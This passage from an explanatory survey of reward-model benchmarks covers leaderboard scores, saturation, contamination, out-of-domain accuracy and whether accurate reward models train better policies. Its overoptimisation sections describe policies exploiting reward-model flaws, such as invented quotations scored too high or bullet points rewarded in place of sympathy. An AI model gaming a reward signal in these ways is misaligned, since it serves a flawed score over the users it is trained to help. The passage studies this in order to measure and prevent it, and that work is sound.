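The scores below come from papers first released in 2026 or published at a conference that year. *Skywork-Reward-V2* first appeared in July 2025, then at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

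| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 (ICLR 2026) |
| RM-Bench | 96.0% | Same model | Same paper |
| PPE, human preference | 79.8% | Same model | Same paper |
| PPE, correctness | 87.2% | Same model | Same paper |
| RMB | 89.3% | Same model | Same paper |
| RewardBench 2 | 90.7% | OpenRS with Qwen3-235B | *Open Rubric System*, February 2026 |
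| JudgeBench | 93.3% | OpenRS with gpt-oss-120b | Same paper |
| RMGAP | 70.0% on pairs, about 49% on groups of four | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Zhou and Li, 2026 |
| Long-form RewardBench | 74.9% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Huang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 74.8% on average | Gemini 3 Flash | Ma and colleagues, 2026 |

The last figure is an average of the three domain scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each. An experimental version of the Skywork 8B model leads on five of the rows. Liu and colleagues trained it on 26 million curated preference pairs, plus pairs that had failed their checks, in which they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The standard version scores one to four points lower on each of these rows. The table leaves out the 82.3% that *Open Rubric System* reports for human preference on PPE, because that score covers only about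 1,200 Chinese pairs, some of which the paper's team had marked as wrongly labelled.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes OpenRS's lead on JudgeBench to a customised evaluation setup. In the paper's tests, Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.8% on JudgeBench without aids. It scored 82.1% with the paper's own system, which lets a judge consult written criteria and run checks, and 89.7% when that system also included OpenRS's evaluation material for each item. So part of the gap between two systems in the table may come from the help the judge received.

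The general-purpose models in the papers above include Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which have successors that may already do better. Prompted judges have improved a lot in a short time. GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 64.9% on RewardBench 2 and 59.8% on JudgeBench, while Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model from 2026, scores about 81% on both.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are a poor measure of quality, as is now the case with RewardBench. At 97.8%, a model gets only about one pair in 45 wrong, and some of those pairs may be mislabeled. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80% to above 90%, scores on newer benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models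 on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data, so the many high scores made progress look broader than it was.

Malik and colleagues found another sign that developers had adapted to the original RewardBench. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which were not tuned to either benchmark. Developers could produce this pattern by choosing among many versions of a model based on RewardBench scores, even if no test pairs were in the training data.

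A more direct problem is contamination, where the training data includes test items or close copies and a model can score well by memorizing them. Older benchmarks are more exposed because they reuse published prompts and have been public for longer. Liu and colleagues drew their training pairs from more than 40 public sources, so some overlap is possible, though a high score is not evidence of it. The general-purpose model behind a judge may also have been originally trained on the test questions. The OpenRS team tuned its written criteria on about 2,000 pairs that appear in none of its four test benchmarks, which rules out leakage at that step but not in the underlying Qwen model.

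Newer tests offer a partial check for contamination. The standard Skywork 8B model based on Llama beats its Qwen3-based counterpart by 10 points on RM-Bench and about 6 on RewardBench 2, but trails it by 2 points on pairs from RMGAP. Both trained on the same 26 million pairs, so contamination would explain the reversal only if the Llama version had memorized more of the test items. It is at least as likely that RMGAP tests a different skill. Distinguishing these explanations would require searching the training data for test items or building new pairs in the same way as the old ones.

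On the human-preference half of PPE, where each label is one person's vote, 79.8% may leave less room for improvement than it seems to.

### What remains hard

Precise instructions are the weakest domain for both systems in the RewardBench 2 table. Most earlier models listed by Malik and colleagues score between 35% and 55% on them. A program can easily check that a response never uses the letter u, but a language model reads text in tokens and has to attend to every word. The size of the judge also matters. OpenRS with the small Qwen3-8B model scores 92.9% on Maths but 26.9% on precise instructions, where guessing would score 25%.

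Chen and colleagues found that giving Qwen3.5-27B access to Python when it acted as a judge raised its overall score on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 81.1% to 82.7%. They also report results on IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether a model can rank several responses by how well they follow instructions. Scores are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The standard Skywork 8B model gets 0.13, Gemini 3 Flash 0.51 and Chen and colleagues' own system 0.52. Good results on the instruction-following part of one benchmark evidently don't guarantee good results on another benchmark.

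Maths is still difficult for scalar-head models, which score a solution without writing out any working. The best of them on the Maths domain of RewardBench 2, the experimental Skywork model, scores 83.1%, whereas OpenRS scores above 90% with every judge tested. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap on long mathematical solutions, where most scalar-head models score around 70% while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 90.2%.

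## Why does accuracy fall on preferences unlike the training data?

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar-head model from 2024, ranks 93.8% of pairs correctly on RewardBench but matches only 56.6% of the human preferences in PPE, where guessing would score 50%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists these scores beside those of its own model, OPRM, which estimates a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The scores in the last row come from Liu and colleagues, who trained their second generation of Skywork models on far more data.

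| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (2024) | 93.8% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| OPRM-Qwen2.5-32B (2026) | 91.3% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 93.7% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 81.2% |

Accuracy falls partly because the other benchmarks are harder. PPE's human preferences are single votes, which no model could match every time, and RMB includes groups of responses as well as pairs. But difficulty alone would leave the models in roughly the same order on every benchmark, and the order changes. OPRM trails the older Skywork model by 2.5 points on RewardBench and beats it by 7 to 15 points on the other benchmarks. The older model seems to have learned something that works much better on RewardBench than on other data.

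### Four ways in which test data can be unfamiliar

The prompts may differ from those in training, as when a model trained on general chat judges computer programs. The responses may come from different language models, whose outputs tend to differ in length and layout. The wording may differ while the meaning stays the same, for instance if someone translates the response about Spain winning Euro 2024 into French.

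The unfamiliar data may also be labelled by a different standard. NVIDIA's guidelines favour the Spain response, but a judge who only counted errors would choose the England response. A reward model that had learned NVIDIA's standard perfectly would get the pair wrong if that judge had labelled it.

A single out-of-domain accuracy usually reflects several of these causes at once. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, tests reward models in-domain on 2,000 held-out pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, and out-of-domain on RewardBench 2. The two tests have different prompts and responses. Their standards also differ, since MultiPref records which response people preferred overall, while much of RewardBench 2 depends on whether a response is correct. RewardBench 2 also mostly requires picking the best of four responses rather than the better of two. Any of these differences could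 explain a lower score on RewardBench 2.

Whether a benchmark is out-of-domain also depends on the reward model's training data. Razin and colleagues trained one set of models on UltraFeedback and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. The maths part of RewardBench was unfamiliar to the UltraFeedback set, whose scalar-head models averaged 62.1% across that part and two other maths and code tests. The same part was familiar material in slightly different wording to the RewardMATH set, whose scalar-head models scored 98.8% on it, higher than on held-out RewardMATH pairs. They averaged 50.5% on UltraFeedback responses and code, no better than guessing.

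A public benchmark may therefore be close to in-domain for a reward model trained on similar prompts and similar kinds of error, even if the training data contains no test items. Some training data may also contain test items. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known contamination.

### New prompts and new response models

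*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied the prompts and the models that wrote the responses separately. It used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every pair in place of people, so the standard of judgement stayed the same.

For each of 51,200 training prompts, Hong and colleagues randomly picked two of the four responses as the training pair and kept the other two for the in-domain test. The second test used new UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from the same 17 models as the training data. The third and fourth tests used responses from four other language models, the third with the training prompts and the fourth with the new prompts.

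For the last three tests, Hong and colleagues report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Without ties, accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.70 means the model ranks 85% of pairs correctly. The table shows their results for ordinary Bradley–Terry training, converted to accuracies.

| Base model | In-domain | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
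|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

Accuracy barely changed on new prompts but fell by about 4 to 6 points on responses from new models. Hong and colleagues conclude that preference data should include responses from many different language models. The result also matters for reinforcement learning, because the policy that produces the responses keeps changing.

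The new prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so they were similar in kind. Razin and colleagues found that changing from chat to maths can reduce accuracy far more.

The fall on new response models may not be entirely due to unfamiliarity either. The original pool ranges from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B, so many of its pairs contain one clearly better response. The four new models are all small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and may produce responses of more similar quality, which would be harder for any reward model to rank. Training another reward model on responses from the four new models and giving it the same test would separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

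### A penalty that keeps scores centred

Hong and colleagues blame the fall on the hidden representation. A scalar-head model's score can be written as a product:

score = (length of the weight vector) × (length of the hidden representation) × (cosine of the angle between them).

The Bradley–Terry loss always falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores widens. The weight vector in the added scoring layer stayed close to length 1 throughout training, so the model has to widen the gap by pushing the hidden representations of the two responses apart. Hong and colleagues found that this makes the lengths of the representations vary more, and that the range of lengths differs between familiar and unfamiliar data. They hypothesize that a model can fit its training pairs through these lengths without learning what makes a response good.

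Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls the average score in each batch towards zero. The Bradley–Terry loss alone does not constrain that average.

It is less clear why the penalty should restrain extreme scores, since a pair scored 50 and −50 averages zero and incurs no penalty. Hong and colleagues say that the penalty pushes hardest on outlying scores, but in the formula as printed, it pushes equally on every response in the batch. Squaring each score separately would produce the effect they describe. Even so, they measured less variation in the lengths after training with the penalty.

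The penalty improved accuracy only slightly. When both the prompts and the response models were new, it added about one point for the two 3-billion-parameter models and less for the smaller ones, so most of the drop in accuracy remained. Results from two other variants give mixed support to the explanation. A loss function that encouraged wider gaps did worse than ordinary training on every test, as expected under the hypothesis. But dividing out the size of the scores, which should have removed the problem, gave the worst results of all.

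On RM-Bench, the penalty changed which pairs the models got wrong more than how many. Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on 80,000 preference pairs published by the Skywork team, and compared them with Skywork's own model trained on those pairs. Without the penalty, accuracy was 88.4% on Easy pairs and 47.8% on Hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. With the strongest penalty, the figures were 81.9% and 55.7%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%.

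So the penalised model relied less on style. Its scoring of content doesn't seem to have improved, because accuracy on Normal pairs, where the styles match, fell from 74.0% to 72.5%. A developer who expects a policy to exploit formatting might still want the penalty.

### Reworded responses

Razin and colleagues studied wording by comparing scalar-head models with implicit reward models, which have no scoring layer. An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities serve as the score:

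score = β × log(probability of the response after training / probability before training),

where β is a fixed number. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a common way to train a policy straight from preference pairs, produces such a model as a by-product. Both types can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, so the comparison isolates how the score is calculated.

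In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Scalar-head and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the scalar-head models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the scores of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

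The cause is how a language model distributes probability. At each position, the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so if training raises the probability of "Spain" as the first word of an answer, other openings such as "The Spanish team" must lose some. An implicit model can therefore lower the score of a good answer because it starts with different words. A scalar-head model calculates its score from the hidden representation, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, so raising the score of one wording usually raises the scores of others with similar meanings.

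The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar-head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
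| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths part of RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models depend heavily on wording, most visibly on the maths part of RewardBench, where their accuracy falls to chance. But they do better than scalar-head models when trained on general chat and tested on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal to future work. Evidently, a reward model can be robust to one kind of change and weak on another.

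They did rule out one popular explanation, that implicit models are weaker because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both implicit and scalar-head models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding these routes is much harder than checking them. The implicit model correctly recognised 99.3% of them in new networks, slightly more than the scalar-head model, but it never wrote a correct one.

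Reliance on particular tokens explains the difference between the two types of model, but not why the scalar-head models also lose almost 9 points when the responses are reworded. The prompts and labels are unchanged, so different prompts cannot be the reason. But some labels may no longer fit the reworded responses. If GPT-4 preferred a response partly for its clear writing, GPT-4.1's paraphrase may have removed that advantage.

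### Do generative models cope better?

For a fair comparison, Razin and colleagues trained a simple generative reward model and scalar-head models on the same pairs. They asked the generative model whether a response was good and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. It behaved much like the scalar-head models, so the test gave no sign that a generative model loses less accuracy on unfamiliar data by drawing on what the underlying language model already knows. But it writes no reasoning before it answers, so the result is only weak evidence about models that do.

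*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reproduces results from the AI company DeepSeek for models with 27 billion parameters, including a scalar-head model and a generative one that writes critiques. The scalar-head model scores higher on PPE, by 68.3% to 64.7% on human preferences and 66.7% to 59.8% on correctness. The generative model scores higher on RewardBench, by 86.9% to 81.7%, and on RMB, by 69.0% to 57.9%. Neither type is more accurate on every benchmark, and their averages without RewardBench are close, at 64.3% for the scalar-head model and 64.5% for the generative one.

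The models differ more when the prompt is reworded. On RMGAP, the benchmark by Zhou and Li, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-235B, which ranks all four responses together, both get about 70% of pairs right. But the Skywork model gives the same ranking under all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. The two models were trained very differently, so the gap can't be attributed to generative scoring itself. When Qwen3-235B scores each response separately, its ranking stays the same 40% of the time, but its accuracy drops to 58%.

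### Judging a solution without the question

A reward model might also do well on familiar data by learning a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with good responses but does not make them good. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, looked for such shortcuts in reward models that score maths solutions. They sampled several solutions to each problem and had the reward models choose the best with the original question, with no question, and with a question from a different problem. The table shows the average share of correct answers across four maths tests.

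| Reward model | No selection | Normal selection | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 8B, scores the outcome, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues call the effect of removing the question minor and conclude that the models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. The effect looks larger as a share of the gain from selection. With the Skywork model, selection adds only 2.1 points, and removing the question reduces that gain by 0.4 points, or about a fifth. With the Llama models, the gain falls by roughly a quarter. Still, these models keep most of their ability to choose a good solution without the question.

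The models may still use the question when they have it. When the Llama models are given the wrong question, their choices are no better than taking a single solution, so they must be comparing the question with the solution. Changing the numbers in the question also altered the Skywork model's scores considerably. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers and states what is being calculated, so a model can often work out the question from it.

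The Skywork model needs to see a complete solution. When the second half was missing, its choices were correct 64.6% of the time, barely better than with no selection.

Coherence helps a reward model identify wrong solutions when they contain visible mistakes. It would not help the model reject a fluent solution to a slightly different problem, which is the kind of response RewardBench 2 uses in its Focus domain. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the models that depend least on the question also lose the most accuracy on unfamiliar data, so it is only a plausible guess that relying on coherence contributes to out-of-domain failure.

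RMGAP's design limits this sort of shortcut. Each of its four responses is the right one for some version of the prompt, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would rank them in the same order every time and score exactly 50% on pairs. The best model scores 70%, so it must use the prompt to some extent. On RewardBench, a model can often identify the chosen response from its general quality alone.

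### When people judge by a different standard

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a reward model predicts what a population would prefer. The test used 25 response pairs from each of six datasets, four of which had supplied the model's training data. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates was 0.73 on the four training datasets and 0.38 on the other two.

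The samples are small, but a rough 95% confidence interval is 0.63 to 0.81 for the familiar data and 0.11 to 0.59 for the unfamiliar data, so the difference is probably real. Unfamiliar data may be harder partly because it contains more matters of taste, and the reward model has learned other people's taste. Prompts with several acceptable answers, on which people reasonably disagree, made up about two thirds of the familiar pairs and four fifths of the unfamiliar ones. Among the unfamiliar pairs, the correlation was 0.25 where there were several acceptable answers and 0.69 where there was a single right answer, though only ten pairs were of the second kind.

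*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) changes only the standard by which options are judged, using simulated people. The models learn to infer a person's preferences from examples of that person's choices. When the test introduced a type of person unlike any in training, models given only each person's choices became much less accurate. Adding how long each person took to choose brought accuracy close to its level on familiar types. A quicker choice suggests a stronger preference, which the choice alone doesn't show.

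Padmakumar and colleagues also added information about how strong each preference was. They had Llama-3-70B judge each training pair ten times and required a wider gap between the scores when its judgments agreed. The correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on unfamiliar data, but only from 0.73 to 0.75 on familiar data.

### Do finer preference labels help?

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, tested finer labels directly. Ordinary training labels say only which response is better. Their version uses a number z between 0 and 1 for the share of people who would prefer the first response, and changes the loss to

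loss = −z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − z) log σ(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. When z is 1 or 0, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The labels came from a larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. Suppose it gives the Spain response a 0.73 chance of being preferred. With binary labels, the pair is recorded as a win for Spain with probability 0.73 and as a win for England otherwise. With five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), the label is 0.8 about 77% of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time, which also averages 0.73. The finest version uses 0.73 itself.

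Liu, Pan and colleagues trained two small models on the Skywork team's 80,000 pairs with each kind of label. They used held-out pairs from the same set as the in-domain test and RewardBench as the out-of-domain test, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 1B, in-domain | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, in-domain | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
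| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels barely changed in-domain accuracy but raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 3 to 5 points. Most of the gain came from adding a single middle level. The same paper proves that finer labels lower a measure of how easily a model can fit noise. Such results normally apply to new data from the same source as the training data, so it is odd that the gain appeared almost entirely on RewardBench. In-domain accuracy may already have been too high to improve much.

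Allowing ties in the labels produced the opposite pattern. In a separate experiment with 32,768 training pairs, Liu, Pan and colleagues replaced a quarter, a half or three quarters of the pairs with ties. In-domain accuracy rose by up to 1.7 points, but RewardBench accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. When every pair was a tie, the models learned nothing useful.

The RewardBench gains in the main experiment could come from at least three sources. Finer labels show how strong a preference is. They are also less noisy, because a random draw can no longer turn a 73% preference into a win for the other side. Finally, they pass on more of what the larger reward model learned, and that model led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. Padmakumar and colleagues' gains could likewise come from what Llama-3-70B learned about unfamiliar topics. Repeating the experiment with labels from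 several human annotators per pair would remove the larger model's influence, and varying the number of annotators whose labels are averaged would show how much the noise matters.

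## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Developers want accurate reward models because they expect them to produce better policies. Testing that expectation means training a policy with each reward model, which takes much longer than measuring accuracy. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Several teams have nevertheless trained policies to test the expectation. In the largest comparison, accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. For reinforcement learning, accuracy helps to identify reward models that would ruin a policy, but it poorly predicts which of the reasonably good ones will train the best policy.

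### Optimisation finds the reward model's mistakes

A policy keeps producing new responses as it trains, so it can expose reward-model flaws that barely affect accuracy on a fixed test set. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an invented quotation, and the reward model scores such responses far too high. A test of 1,000 pairs would include about two of them, so the flaw would lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. A best-of-4 sample would also rarely contain one. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the reward model would then rank it first. Reinforcement learning would make invented quotations more common, because each high score for one makes the policy more likely to write another.

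Overoptimisation is the point at which the reward model's scores keep rising but the true quality of the responses levels off or falls. The standard early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges to check true quality at lower cost. It measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model by their KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score in that study first rose with the square root of the divergence, then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that DPO shows a similar decline, even though it trains no separate reward model.

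The decline also appears when a program checks the answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced PPE, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models choose among up to 32 short Python programs. With many of the reward models, results eventually got worse as the number of programs to choose from grew.

The newest measurement, which Aouad and colleagues published in September 2026, shows how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the team trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The team recorded the highest average gold score that each one reached at any number of responses. This peak followed the formula

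peak gain ≈ a + b√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For the smallest reward model, the formula explains 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line in M explains 57.1%. Using log M without the square root explains 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

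The formula comes from a simple model of selection. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n responses is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses, so it can't support a larger gain than picking the best of that many. Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, and it risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, the usual estimate of K is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.0 for 8,192.

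More preference data usually makes a reward model more accurate, so these results suggest that better reward models help, with steeply diminishing returns. But the theory assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalise to similar responses. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

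### Best-of-N tracks accuracy better than PPO does

Malik and colleagues tested both uses with the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model trained on sample answers but not yet on preferences. For best-of-N, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models chose one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average test result of the responses it chose was 0.87.

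The team deliberately picked a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 therefore applies to cases where choosing well can improve the result.

For reinforcement learning, the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, with 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1% on nine tests. The table gives the range of results for each group of reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so results are comparable only within a column.

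| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, built on the policy or its descendant | 9 | 49.8–68.5% | 48.0–53.8% | 59.5–60.7% |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4% | 20.8–49.8% | 38.0–56.4% |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6% | 54.7–56.4% | 54.5–56.4% |
| Built on the policy, trained only on Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.8–67.1% | 49.2–50.0% | 57.0–58.5% |

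Seven of the nine strong reward models started from the policy itself, and two from a later version of it that had also been through reinforcement learning. The nine models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span only 1.2. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.26, so within this group the more accurate reward models produced, if anything, slightly worse policies. Most of the 1.2 points may be chance, because two of the nine had the same starting model, training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and their policies still scored 0.8 points apart.

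The correlation between accuracy and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst one, which scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2 and produced a policy that scored only 38.0%. Among the nine strong models, the correlation with best-of-16 results similarly drops from 0.71 to 0.35 without the lowest scorer. The 0.87 correlation across 113 reward models is more reliable, though it is also raised by the very wide range of quality among them.

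The policy may have been close to its limit. Another version of Tulu, trained with DPO on the preference data that most of the reward models used, scores 60.3%, in the middle of the range for the nine. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training) across various settings. A reward model would still look good if its policy improved and then collapsed, so the experiment may hide differences in how soon overoptimisation begins.

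### Matching the reward model to the policy

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses, but they were among the worst for PPO. Two reward models with the same training data and settings differed only in their starting model, which was the Tulu policy for one and Llama Instruct for the other. The Llama version scored higher on RewardBench 2 (72.6% against 68.0%) and best-of-16 (56.4% against 53.8%). However, the policy trained with it reached only 54.5% after PPO, barely above its starting score, while the policy trained with the Tulu version reached 60.4%.

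Both starting models were trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch comes only from their later training. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained. They advise developers to train a reward model from their own policy's base model, using a high-scoring reward model's recipe, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

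The reason for the gap is unclear. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore push a Tulu policy towards a style that doesn't suit it. But this bias did no visible harm in best-of-16, so if it explains the gap, it would have to become a problem only as the policy changes.

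The prompts used to train the reward model also matter. With the same starting model and settings, a reward model trained on the Skywork pairs scored 65.8% on RewardBench 2, while one trained on Tulu's preference data scored 58.9%. But after PPO, the policy trained with the Skywork reward model scored 58.5%, and the one trained with the Tulu reward model scored 60.3%. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so they were out-of-domain for the Skywork reward model. The gap between the two policies is smaller than the one between starting models, and it rests on very few runs.

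All of these results come from one policy, and every reward model tested splits text into tokens the same way as that policy. This excluded other model families, so it is unknown whether a reward model from an unrelated family would do even worse.

### When people judge the trained policies

Frick and colleagues took nine reward models that did well on the original RewardBench and had each one score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another picked at random became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using DPO, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models.

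The trained policies had Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored slightly below the original, though well within the margin of error. Accuracy on PPE's human preferences best predicted the policies' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores, which may be partly because RewardBench is saturated, with all nine reward models scoring high on it.

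DPO used the reward models in a way much closer to best-of-N, so this result does not necessarily contradict the PPO results. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the starting policy and never scored responses written after the policy began to change. Frick and colleagues caution that online methods such as PPO may be more prone to overoptimisation and may require different qualities in a reward model.

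The conditions also favoured a high correlation, because the test preferences, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The 0.77 correlation is therefore evidence that in-domain accuracy predicts in-domain results. It is weaker evidence that a reward model's score on a general benchmark predicts how well a policy trained for a different purpose will perform.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

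A generative reward model's written explanation can show that it reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The reward model correctly prefers the first, but its explanation praises the bullet points. The verdict still counts as correct when accuracy is measured, but a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

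Lai and colleagues measure this with a stricter score, the F-Score, which is the share of pairs for which the verdict is right and the explanation matches a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, using human reviewers' comments for HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's preference data. It also judged whether the explanations matched, and its judgements agreed closely with human annotators' on 53 examples.

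The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But when RRM-32B gets the verdict right, its explanation fails to match 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using PPO with each reward model, rewarding the policy whenever the reward model preferred its response to one from another language model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

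Across all the reward models used for training, the policy's average result correlates at 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and at 0.95 with the F-Score. These figures appear to rest on seven reward models, and most of the gap between them comes from one, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the F-Score. The experiment therefore gives good reason to check reward models' explanations for failures like RRM-32B's, but only weak evidence that the F-Score is better at ranking ordinary reward models.

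One of the other comparisons is evidence against the F-Score. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a reward model using only the correctness of its verdicts, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its F-Score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy trained with it still improved slightly, from 59.1% to 59.4%. When they rewarded the model only if both the verdict and the explanation were right, its F-Score reached 54.0% and the policy's average reached 61.7%, the best result in the study. This reward model also had the highest accuracy of the seven, at 76.3%.

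### Errors that do no harm

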